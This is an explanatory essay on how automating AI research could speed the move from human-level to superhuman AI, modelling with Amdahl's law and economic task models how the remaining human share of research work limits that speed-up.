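# Whether automating AI research would shorten the time from human-level to superhuman AI, and how much the remaining human part matters

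## How AI systems help to build their successors, and what would count as slow progress

AI companies use their existing AI systems to help develop the next ones, a practice usually called AI R&D automation. Agents (AI programs that carry out a task over many steps without asking for input at each one) write code, run experiments and, in some projects, suggest what to try. This creates a development loop in which each generation of AI systems helps produce a more capable one, which can then take on more of the research. Progress could therefore speed up, which would matter most during the transition from AI systems about as capable as people to systems far beyond them. But people still do part of the work, and they do not get much faster from one generation of models to the next. How much of the work would have to stay with people for the transition to stay slow?

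Here, a human-level AI system does nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled people, and a superhuman system does nearly all of it much better than the best people. The more familiar labels are "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "artificial superintelligence", but people disagree about AGI in particular. According to CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*, Stanford University calls the term "controversial", Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang thinks AGI is already here, and OpenAI's Sam Altman finds it "not a super useful term". Using nearly all cognitive work as the test removes part of the disagreement. For example, a system that writes excellent code but can't keep track of a six-month project is not human-level in this sense.

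### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. Developers produce it in a large training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers until it does well on enormous amounts of text, code and practice problems. No company can afford to test every idea at that size, so researchers do most of their work on smaller models and include only the changes that look good there in the large run.

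Suppose a team suspects that a model would learn mathematics faster if its practice problems came in a different order. Someone first has to choose the direction by deciding whether this idea deserves people and chips that could go to other ideas. The team then designs an experiment, choosing which orders to compare, what size of model to use, and how big a difference would be convincing. An engineer writes the code. Someone launches the experiment on a computing cluster that other teams also want to use, monitors it, and restarts it when it crashes. Then the team interprets the results. The new order may have helped, but it may have done so only because of a bug, or it may help small models and not large ones. Based on the team's interpretation, the people in charge decide whether to include the change in the large training run. Afterwards, they test what the finished model can do and whether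 it is safe to release, and the weaknesses they find suggest new directions.

Researchers repeat the earlier steps many times before each large run. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a 2024 study with eight participants, describes the work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. The participants said they come up with hypotheses quickly but take longer to implement them.

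*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It divides the same work by job. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and allocate computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and collect data. The paper also ranks the tasks roughly by how hard each looks to automate, from engineering as the easiest, through conducting experiments and then generating ideas, to strategy and leadership as the hardest.

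### Which steps AI does now

According to the *Technical primer* (November 2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents now write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose ideas and test them. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

"AI does the engineering" is too broad a description, because agents succeed at some engineering tasks much more often than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeed on their own in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the software that runs finished models. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. OpenAI cautions that some of that rise may come from changes in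 which tasks researchers hand over, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026) repeats this caveat.

In 2024, Epoch AI's interviewees unanimously expected automation over the following five years to centre on coding and debugging rather than on creating hypotheses or analysing results. The prediction about coding has held up, but the one about analysis looks less certain. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between August and October 2026, agents at OpenAI succeeded at 58% of analytical assignments and only 43% of those that involved building research infrastructure. I would not rely heavily on this comparison, because it comes from a single laboratory, whose researchers may delegate only the easier analysis.

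[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should read: "That comparison deserves some caution, since it comes from a single laboratory and researchers may delegate only the easier analysis."]

TechRadar also lists research judgement and experiment planning among the agents' weaknesses, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining staff, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they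 named. These are recollections by staff of the company that makes Codex, but they suggest that people no longer develop all the ideas on their own.

Two experiments that gave AI agents whole research problems had very different results. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents outperformed human researchers. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen, and the best attempts reached 15% of the human technique's gain. But the agents were held to different standards. In the safety experiment, they ran for over 800 hours in total and were compared with two people who had roughly a week, according to Business Standard's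 *Recursive self-improvement explained*. Owen and Bye compared theirs with a technique that had already proved good enough for a paper. People chose the problem in both experiments, so neither tests whether agents can choose what to research.

### Assistance, delegation and a loop with no people

People use the same phrase, "AI building AI", for AI that assists people, AI that does most of the tasks, and AI that builds its successors with no people involved.

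Researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, as the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out in CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). With this kind of assistance, a person decides what to do, does much of the work, and saves time on some tasks.

When AI does most of the tasks, a person gives it whole assignments and checks the results. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. AI has a substantial part in more than 90% of the company's research work, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a letter from AISI to the British prime minister. Yet Anthropic has recorded no fully autonomous process for developing new models. The share of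 research attributed to AI therefore depends on whether a laboratory counts work in which AI has a substantial part, work that AI leads, or work that AI does autonomously.

In a loop with no people, AI systems would choose the direction, do the work, judge the results and train a successor that does the same again. AISI calls this "recursive self-improvement", but companies disagree on the term, and CityNews found that some apply it to any feedback from AI into model development. Recursive self-improvement in that loose sense has gone on for years, while the strict version has not begun, so a claim that it is "near" means little without a definition. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a preprint by researchers in China that defines five levels, from development led largely by people to systems that direct their own development.

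The difference between automating nearly all of AI research and automating all of it can be large. If a person has to approve each experiment and takes a week to do so, the AI agents wait a week, however many there are.

### Good's argument, and the time it leaves out

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, gave the classic argument for a runaway loop in 1965. If a machine surpassed people in every intellectual activity, it would also surpass them at designing machines. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Those machines could then design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and Toner and colleagues quote his prediction that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

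These premises don't specify how long a round takes, and the total time depends on that. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds fits into two years, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2. If every round takes a year, ten rounds take ten years. If improvements get harder to find faster than the designers get better at finding them, the rounds lengthen and there is no explosion. Good also starts from a machine that already beats people at everything. Before that point, people do some of the steps, and a round can't be shorter than the time those steps take.

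The loop can start before Good's machine exists. *Why Copilot Accelerates Timelines*, a forum post from 2022, treats people and their AI tools as one system that improves itself, with people involved throughout. Its example is a coding assistant that correctly completes 1% of a developer's lines. Developers become about 1% faster, so the next version arrives a little sooner and completes more lines, which speeds up developers again. On this view, the time from human-level to superhuman AI could shrink to months or years even before any AI system can improve itself unaided.

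A commenter on the post pointed out that the example works only if each version takes less than 1% more work to develop than the last. More generally, the length of a round is the work it requires divided by the productivity of whoever does it, so rounds get shorter only while productivity grows by a larger factor than the work. Another commenter objected that people are slower than machines, and that a process with a slow part and a fast part can go no faster than the slow part. This limits how much a loop that includes both people and AI systems can accelerate, but the loop can still shorten the time from human-level to superhuman AI.

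### Distance and speed-up

The time from human-level to superhuman AI depends on the distance between them and the speed-up. The distance is measured in years at the old pace, which is the pace of progress before AI did a notable part of the research. The speed-up is the pace of AI progress divided by that old pace. If the speed-up is constant, the time is the distance divided by the speed-up. A distance of ten years would take five years with a speed-up of 2 and one year with a speed-up of 10.

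Nobody knows how large the gap is between human-level and superhuman AI, but AISafety.info, a site with introductory articles on AI risk, gives some reasons to think it is small. In chess and Go, AI went from matching the best players to far surpassing them within years, and the human range may be a small slice of the possible range of intelligence. Board games are weak evidence because they have a clear score and allow unlimited practice, and much research has neither. The evaluation nonprofit METR made a first measurement of the speed-up at Anthropic and put it at about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

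The speed-up can also change along the way. If AI makes the first half of the same ten years' worth of progress at a speed-up of 2 and the second half at 10, the first half takes two and a half years and the second takes six months, for a total of three years. Averaging the two speed-ups to get 6 would wrongly give twenty months, because most of the calendar time passes in the slower half, when people still do a lot of the work.

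Speed-ups of 2 and 10 are useful thresholds for defining "slow progress." If the speed-up stays below 2, getting from human-level to superhuman AI takes more than half as long as it would have at the old pace. If it stays below 10, the transition takes more than a tenth as long. Neither threshold guarantees much calendar time, because that also depends on how long the transition would have taken at the old pace. A speed-up of 2 would shorten a two-year transition to one year, while a speed-up of 10 would shorten a thirty-year transition to three.

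How much people limit the speed-up depends on the human share, which is the part of the original research time that went into the steps people still do. Suppose a project took 100 days when people did everything, and agents take over steps that used to fill 60 of them. The human share is 40%, even if people no longer write any code. Business Standard reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, but the human share there could still have been 20% or more, because choosing a direction and puzzling over results take time but produce little code. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that a great deal of AI research reduces to software engineering. If so, the human share could fall a long way without AI systems having any brilliant ideas.

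Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about what will happen next to the human part of AI research. Some tasks might resist automation and become a bottleneck, limiting overall progress however much the other tasks improve. AI might instead take over those tasks too, raising research productivity to 10, 100 and then 1,000 times the human level. Or progress might keep requiring new kinds of human contribution as fast as AI takes over the old ones. Capabilities might also level off even as AI does more and more of the research, because its discoveries are no longer enough to sustain the next round. Toner and colleagues doubt that early evidence will settle the matter. For example, when models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, someone who expected slow progress could blame limited intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame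 poor software tools that engineers would soon fix.

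## A research project in which people keep a fixed share of the work

A hypothetical research project has 100 steps. Each step takes people one day and can't begin until the one before it ends, so the project takes 100 days. AI agents then take over 90 of the steps, leaving a human share of 10%. The steps people keep might include choosing the question, approving the expensive experiments and judging the results.

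If the agents work 100 times as fast as people did, they finish their 90 steps in 0.9 days. People still need 10 days for theirs, so the project takes 10.9 days, a speed-up of about 9.2. Agents that worked 1,000 times as fast would finish their part in about two hours, but the speed-up would only rise to 9.9. It can't go above 10, because the ten human days remain even if the agents need no time.

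Suppose for now that AI progress consists of projects like this one, carried out one after another. Finishing each project 9.2 times as fast would then make AI progress 9.2 times as fast.

### Amdahl's law

Write h for the human share and s for how many times faster AI does the rest. The human steps take a fraction h of the old time, and the AI steps take (1 − h)/s of it. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

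speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

This is Amdahl's law. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can be divided among them. When s is very large, (1 − h)/s is close to zero and the speed-up approaches 1/h.

The law is useful for checking claims about speeding up a single step. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, considers agents that write candidate designs 20 times as fast as before. If writing used to take 20% of the time, the whole job goes only 1.235 times as fast, and infinitely fast writing would make it 1.25 times as fast. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the law to whole fields. He roughly guesses that AI could accelerate perhaps 90% of the work in pure mathematics, which allows at most a tenfold speed-up, but only 30% of the work in commercial aviation, which allows at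 most a speed-up of about 1.4 times. He adds that these shares could change once AI passes some threshold.

Most of the speed-up comes from automating the last few steps. With agents that take no time, automating the first 50 steps gives a speed-up of 2, automating the next 40 raises it to 10, and automating 9 more raises it to 100. A laboratory that has automated half of its research may therefore see only a modest speed-up, which would be poor evidence about what automating the rest would do. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones similarly argues that growth in the whole economy accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of the "weak links".

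### How much people would have to keep

To keep the speed-up below some multiple k, the project has to take more than 1/k of its old time, so h + (1 − h)/s has to be greater than 1/k. Collecting the terms with h gives

h > (1/k − 1/s) / (1 − 1/s)

If h equals the right-hand side, the speed-up is exactly k. The table gives this threshold for several speeds of AI.

| How many times faster AI does its steps | Human share for a speed-up of 2 | For a speed-up of 10 | For a speed-up of 100 |
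|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.5% | none needed | none needed |
| 20 | 47.4% | 5.3% | none needed |
| 100 | 49.5% | 9.1% | none needed |
| unlimited | 50% | 10% | 1% |

"None needed" means that the AI itself is too slow to push the speed-up past that multiple, even with no people involved.

If AI is very fast, people would have to keep work that took half of the original research time to hold progress below twice its old pace. That is a lot of work to withhold from machines that could do it almost instantly. Holding progress below ten times the old pace would require keeping only a tenth, or half a day in a five-day week, and researchers plausibly spend at least that long on tasks they would be slow to hand over. But the formula holds the human share h fixed, and better AI may take over those tasks too.

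Nobody knows what h is for AI research as a whole. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, write that researchers lack data on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how strongly those tasks would limit progress.

### A few slow steps

Suppose now that 5 of the 100 steps take ten days each and the other 95 take 50 days in total. If AI does those 95 steps instantly, the project takes 50 days instead of 100, a speed-up of 2. The human share is 50%, even though AI does 95% of the steps, because the share depends on how long the steps took before automation.

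The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions two parts of AI research that benchmark results don't account for, and these might be steps that AI can't accelerate. Researchers have to deal with ambiguous goals, and they often wait a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved the model. Part of that wait is for computers, but under Amdahl's law, a step that AI can't accelerate limits the project in the same way whether a person or a machine is slow.

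Agents can also make the human steps longer. Agents that run many more experiments leave people more results to read, including more that look right but are wrong. In the earlier example, people keep 10 steps and AI does the other 90 a hundred times as fast. If the AI's output triples the time people spend on their steps, those steps take 30 days instead of 10. The project then takes 30.9 days, and the speed-up falls from 9.2 times to about 3.2.

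The share of the work people would have to keep depends on how long each human step takes. If people keep a share h of the original work, each human step takes m times as long as before, and AI does everything else instantly, the speed-up is 1/(mh). To hold the speed-up to k, people would therefore have to keep a share of 1/(mk). With m = 3, they could hold the speed-up to 10 by keeping 3.3% of the original work, or to 2 by keeping 17%. But AI can also shorten the human steps, for example by preparing a summary before a decision. If it halves them, people would have to keep 20% of the original work to hold the speed-up to 10.

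### Letting people change tasks

So far every step has waited for the one before it. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that the length of a real project depends on the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, on competition for shared resources, and on whether the right person is available. If the ten human steps form two independent chains of five and two people work on them in parallel, the human part takes five days and the speed-up can reach 17. If one person does all ten, and each step waits half a day because that person is asleep or in a meeting, the project takes 15.9 days and the speed-up is only 6.3.

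Treating research as a queue of steps also ignores that teams can substitute one task for another. They can run more experiments to make up for a poorly chosen hypothesis, or think harder and run fewer. Economists measure how easily more of one task makes up for less of another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, it can't make up for it at all, just as extra wheels are no use to a factory that has run out of car bodies. For any σ below 1, doing more of the other tasks can help a little, but the scarce task still limits the result.

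Benjamin Jones (2025) builds a model of research from this idea in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In the model, the effect of AI depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks between tasks are. A low σ means strong bottlenecks.

A simplified version fits the 100-step project. Treat the steps as 100 equally important tasks that people can do in any order, and write r for the amount of effective work that goes into a task. The total research input R is then

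R = (average of r^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Before AI, r is 1 for every task, so R is 1. The formula is easiest to follow at σ = 0.5, where (σ − 1)/σ is −1 and R is 1 divided by the average of 1/r. If AI does 90 of the 100 tasks without limit, r is enormous for those tasks and 1/r is practically zero. If the people on the remaining ten tasks carry on as before, 1/r is still 1 for each. The average over all 100 tasks is then 10/100, or 0.1, so R is 10.

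The ceiling also depends on what happens to the people who used to do the other 90 tasks. If they all move to the ten that remain, each of those tasks gets ten times as much work, and 1/r for each falls to 0.1. The average across all 100 tasks then falls to 0.01, and R rises to 100. So with the same AI and the same human share of 10%, the ceiling on research input is 10 if the displaced people can't help with the remaining tasks and 100 if they all can.

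The same steps work for any σ below 1. The exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative, so the terms for the AI's tasks vanish as its output grows. What remains is h × r^((σ−1)/σ), and raising this to the power σ/(σ − 1) gives r × h^(−σ/(1−σ)). If people stay where they are, r is 1 and the ceiling is

h^(−σ/(1−σ))

If they move, r is 1/h and the ceiling is

h^(−1/(1−σ))

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) proves the formula for people who move, assuming a fixed number of researchers who go wherever they add most. Amdahl's law is the case in which they stay where they are and σ is 0.5. With s = 100, for instance, the average of 1/r is 0.1 + 0.9/100 = 0.109, so R is about 9.2, as in the original project.

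Much therefore depends on whether adding people speeds up the remaining tasks. Ten people can read a thousand experiment logs about ten times as fast as one person, but they can't make a single decision ten times as fast, and they may well take longer. If most of the human tasks are decisions of this kind, the lower ceiling is the better guide, and a laboratory can't get past it by reassigning its engineers.

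The higher ceiling is also harder to reach. Suppose that AI supplies 100 times as much work as the original staff. If people stay put, research input is 9.2, close to its ceiling of 10. If they move, it is about 55, far below its ceiling of 100, and reaching 92 takes 1,000 times the staff's work. That much AI work may be achievable. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems match expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands it employs.

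These ceilings apply to research input, and progress may speed up by less because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Tadepalli's model accounts for this, so doubling research input can make progress less than twice as fast. For example, if the pace of progress rose only with the square root of research input, a hundred times the input would make progress ten times as fast. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which could reduce the speedup further.

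### How strong the bottlenecks are

The ceilings are very sensitive to σ. The table gives the ceilings for a human share of 10%, along with the human share that would cap research input at ten times its old level, however good the AI.

| σ | Ceiling if people stay | Ceiling if people move | Share needed for a ceiling of 10, if people stay | Share needed, if people move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | any share at all | 10% |
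| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 10% | 32% |
| 0.61 | 37 | 367 | 23% | 41% |
| 0.67 | 100 | 1,000 | 32% | 46% |
| 0.83 | 76,000 | 760,000 | 62% | 68% |

Tadepalli uses a central value of 0.61 for σ and a range of 0 to 0.83. Over that range, the gain with a human share of 10% could be anything from zero to so large that the ceiling hardly matters. The central value comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy. Such models usually draw on estimates of how well machines replace labour across the economy, and research tasks may not combine in the same way.

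Evidence closer to research comes from a 2019 study in which Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated the strength of bottlenecks separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found bottlenecks in every field, with a median σ of about 0.5. However, the study relied on differences between the people involved, and machines that do one task a million times faster might not combine with the rest of the work the way a better colleague does.

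He also gives an example from his own field, economics. A computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of economics has not sped up nearly as much. Charles Jones also uses matrices as an example, and he attributes the gap to the choices people still have to make, such as which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Slow progress in economics is weaker evidence of strong bottlenecks than it looks, because it is also compatible with weak ones if inverting matrices was never a large part of the work. Suppose that task made up 1% of research and σ were 1, so that more output on one task could raise the total without limit. Doing it a million times faster would then raise the total by only 15%.

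### Where Benjamin Jones's model differs

The simplified project starts with no machines and a fixed number of people. Benjamin Jones instead starts with a fixed research budget, which a laboratory divides between people and machines at given prices. Machines already do some of the tasks, and he often assumes that these tasks take a third of the budget. As AI improves, the laboratory spends less on the automated tasks and uses the savings to pay people for the tasks that remain.

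His bottleneck parameter, θ, equals (σ − 1)/σ, so his usual case of θ = −1 is σ = 0.5. If people keep a fraction ρ of the tasks they do today, and machines take a fraction x of the budget at the start, unlimited AI raises the rate of progress by at most

(ρ(1 − x))^(−1/(1−σ))

With x = 0, this is the formula for people who move, with ρ in place of h. With x = 1/3, ρ = 10% and σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 225 instead of 100. The tasks that people keep used to take 10% of two-thirds of the budget, or one-fifteenth. Once everything else costs almost nothing, the whole budget goes to those tasks and buys 15 times as much human work. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 15 squared.

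This result is generous to AI in one respect, because it depends on a laboratory finding 15 times as many people who can do the hardest parts of its research and hiring them at today's wages. Jones assumes that hiring doesn't change wages, which makes sense for a small part of the economy, but several AI companies competing for the same few people would push wages up. If the extra money bought no additional human work, the ceiling would be much closer to the one for people who stay.

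The model also compares two ways for AI to improve, by taking over more tasks and by getting better at the tasks it has. Again with σ = 0.5, making all of today's research machines infinitely productive would multiply the rate of progress by only 2.25 if people kept all of their current tasks. A tenfold increase is impossible until AI takes over roughly half of those tasks. Beyond that point, the productivity gain AI needs for a tenfold increase falls as it takes over more tasks, from about 100 times at 60% to about 10 times at 80%.

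Jones suggests measuring the share of tasks with benchmarks such as PaperBench, which divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. In 2025 the best AI system could replicate 21% of the work. Counting tasks can mislead in the same way as counting steps, because 8,000 small tasks may take less time than a handful of large ones. Because it tests replication, PaperBench also leaves out deciding what to study, which is part of the work that people seem most likely to keep.

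### Skipping, replacing and repeating the human steps

All of these ceilings depend on people having to do the human steps about as well as before. A laboratory in a hurry might question that requirement.

A laboratory could skip some of the human steps. If it drops 5 of the 10 and nothing replaces them, the project takes 5.9 days and the speed-up is 17. But if the dropped steps were checks, some projects will fail and have to start again. If every failure is obvious at the end and takes no extra time to detect, skipping the checks is still faster on average as long as more than 54% of projects succeed, since 5.9 days divided by 0.54 is about the original 10.9. Errors that nobody notices are more of a problem, because later projects build on them. Benjamin Jones notes that in many fields one failed task can ruin the whole result. He expects laboratories to respond by adding checks, so AI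 that can reliably check its own work might matter more than AI that produces more of it.

A laboratory could also replace a slow step with a different one. An automated test can sometimes replace a person's judgement. Chan and colleagues give an example where the slow step is a new training run that takes three months or more. Instead of waiting for it, developers can keep improving a model they already have. Laboratories can also choose projects that need few human steps. Even if each project has a fixed human share, the human share of a laboratory's work as a whole falls as it does more of these projects. But the laboratory loses whatever it would have learned from the projects it gave up, which could be a lot if the important ideas need the most human judgement.

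Finally, AI might do a human step badly but make up for it with many attempts. Suppose an experienced researcher's choice of research direction works 20% of the time and an AI's works 1% of the time. The AI needs about 22 attempts to match the researcher's 20% chance of a success. If it works 100 times as fast as a person, 22 attempts at a one-day step take less than six hours. This works if a quick test can identify the success. Otherwise, a person has to look through 22 mostly bad results, which makes the human step longer.

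Tadepalli doubts that quantity can replace quality in research as a whole. Standard growth models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and Chan and colleagues similarly doubt that a very large number of mediocre researchers could replace one genius. Yet Tadepalli's own model treats better work and more work as interchangeable within each task. He finds this easier to accept for a single task than for all of research, and it probably is for writing code that has to pass a test, but this is much less clear for choosing a research direction.

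### Decisions that agents can't predict

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives a reason to expect that a larger project would need more human work, rather than the same few decisions at the top. In this single-author paper's stylised model, a project is a long series of small decisions, and a fixed fraction of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't predict what the person wants and the person has to specify it. If 10 decisions in a project of 100 are novel, then 100 are novel in a project of 1,000. People also check the agent's output, correct its mistakes and divide up the work, all in proportion to the number of decisions. Better agents reduce the human effort per decision, but doubling the size of the project still doubles the effort.

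Checking an AI agent's work reduces the speed-up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time gets all of 100 steps right only 37% of the time. For an 80% chance of no errors between checks, someone has to check after every 22 steps, or after every 4 if the agent is right only 95% of the time. In the project where AI does 90 steps, that means about 4 checks with the better agent and about 22 with the worse one. If each check takes half a day, the speed-up falls from 9.2 to about 7.8 with the better agent and 4.6 with the worse one.

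Liang admits that the proportional growth is "essentially bookkeeping", since it follows from the assumptions. The paper's simulations use the same assumptions, so they don't test whether real projects behave this way. Human effort stops growing with the size of the project if the goal is completely clear and a machine can check the result. Some AI research meets both conditions, such as reaching the same test score with less computing power. Liang replies that people often discover what they want only when they see what an agent proposes, which seems more likely for a new research programme than for a test score.

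The model is also less informative about speed if AI makes the novel decisions itself. Liang argues that insights must come one after another because each depends on the results of the last, so adding agents doesn't help. But an AI system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could reach in a few days the insights that would take a person a year.

Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail if agents learn during a project. Suppose an agent gradually learns what the person wants, so that the first decision is certain to be novel, the second has a 1/2 chance of being novel, the third a 1/3 chance, and so on. People would then need to make about 5 decisions in a project of 100, and only about 7 in a project of 1,000.

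## A human share that shrinks as AI improves

In the 100-step project, people keep the same ten steps however good the agents become. *Economic growth given machine intelligence*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2001), drops that restriction in a model of a whole economy. Either people or computers can fill each of a continuous range of jobs, and people's advantage over computers varies from job to job. As computers get cheaper, they take over more jobs, starting with those where the human advantage is smallest. They hardly affect growth while they do few jobs. Once they do most jobs, the economy grows much faster, partly because the number of machine workers, unlike the human population, can rise as quickly as demand for them.

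In a simpler version of the model, output doubles every 16 years without intelligent machines and every 18 months once they can replace all human labour. Hanson also considers an economy in which some jobs stay human, perhaps because customers value service from a real person. If human labour keeps a fifth of its old weight in production, output doubles every 27 months, so growth is a third slower than with full automation. The effect is mild because Hanson's formula corresponds to σ = 1, at which plentiful machine work can always make up for scarce human work. When σ is below 1, the human jobs limit the speed of the whole process, which runs at machine speed only once the last of them is gone.

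Hanson also tried a version of his model in which technology improves with experience, which is closer to the development loop. He chose learning rates that reproduce the 16-year doubling time. Lowering the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. The precise figures mean little, but with feedback this strong, small changes in the weight of human labour have very large effects on growth.

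A similar calculation for a laboratory shows that how long progress stays slow depends on how fast the human share of the work shrinks, as well as on its size today. Suppose AI takes no time over its own steps and people start with a share of 50%, so research goes twice as fast as before. If the share stays at 50%, the laboratory needs almost six years to make progress that would have taken 11.5 years at the old pace. If the share instead halves every year, the laboratory gets equally far in 2.3 years, and by then research is going ten times as fast as it originally did. People still do at least a tenth of the original work throughout.

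### Davidson's forecast of 2023

Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, built a shrinking human share into his forecast in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He ranked AI systems by effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. His best guess was that a system that could automate all the tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as one that could automate 20%, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

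In his best-guess scenario, human effort and investment alone would cover that distance in about 12 years. With AI taking over tasks along the way, it would take about five years, or 2.4 times as fast on average. That speed-up includes AI's effects on chip design and on the money available for training. When he allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, the median fell to about three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. He expected superhuman systems within a further year, because AI that could do all the work would multiply software research effort more than tenfold, and software was already doubling in efficiency about once a year.

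Davidson's later papers test whether AI progress would keep accelerating and do not update the three-year figure. As Tadepalli describes them, his 2025 papers with Daniel Eth and Thomas Houlden assume that machines already do all AI research, and examine whether it would speed up on a fixed stock of chips. It would if each doubling of total research effort more than doubled the efficiency of the software. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate was 1.2 doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Progress would accelerate at the high end of that range and slow down at the low end, so the result is much less definite than the 2023 forecast. In 2026, Davidson and three co-authors returned to the speed of automation, treating AI research as one part of a feedback loop that runs through the whole economy.

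### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Tadepalli starts earlier, while people still do some of the research. He adapts the task model that Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied to the wider economy. Some research tasks are human-only, and either people or AI can do the rest. The tasks combine with σ below 1, and the numbers of researchers and chips are fixed, so that only better software can speed things up. If A is the level of AI technology, then

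human-only share = A^(−μ)

AI work per unit of computing power = c × A^η

where c is a constant. The capability elasticity μ measures how fast AI takes over tasks it couldn't do before: a 1% rise in A shrinks the human-only share by μ%. The efficiency elasticity η measures how fast AI gets cheaper at tasks it can already do: a 1% rise in A gets η% more work out of the same chips. Doing an automated task better also counts as a gain in efficiency.

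With μ = 1, each doubling of technology halves the human-only share. With σ = 0.5, the ceiling on research input is 1 divided by the square of that share, if displaced researchers move to the remaining tasks. So as the share falls from 50% to 25% to 12.5%, the ceiling rises from 4 to 16 to 64 times the old research input.

But a laboratory gets near its ceiling only if it has enough AI work. The table shows research input, as a multiple of its level before AI, for a laboratory with σ = 0.5.

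| | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chips supply 10 times the staff's work | 3.6 | 11 |
| Chips supply 1,000 times the staff's work | 4.0 | 93 |

If AI can do half of the tasks, making it 100 times cheaper to run raises research input only from 3.6 to 4.0, because people still have to do the other half. If AI instead learns to do 90% of the tasks at the old cost, research input rises to 11. Automating more tasks at that cost can't raise it further, because the people and chips together can do only 11 times as much work as the original staff. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and is also 100 times cheaper to run, research input reaches 93.

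Progress also has to overcome the fact that good ideas get harder to find. Writing R for research input, Tadepalli assumes that

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

where δ is a constant, λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Progress keeps accelerating only if both of these conditions hold:

λη > β

λμ/(1 − σ) > β

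The first requires the supply of AI work to grow fast enough, and the second requires the limit set by people to rise fast enough.

For example, take λ = 1, and suppose that each doubling of technology requires three times as much research as the last. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the ceiling quadruples with each doubling, which is more than the threefold increase needed. But if η = 1, the supply of AI work only doubles, so each doubling of technology eventually takes 1.5 times as long as the last, even though AI automates half of the remaining human work each time. If η = 2, the supply of AI work also quadruples, and each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. If one doubling then takes a year, it and any number of later doublings take less than four years in total.

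The human-only share never reaches zero in this model. With μ = 1, it is about 0.1% after ten doublings. So progress can run away even if people always have to do some of the work, as long as their share shrinks fast enough.

### Which limit is tighter

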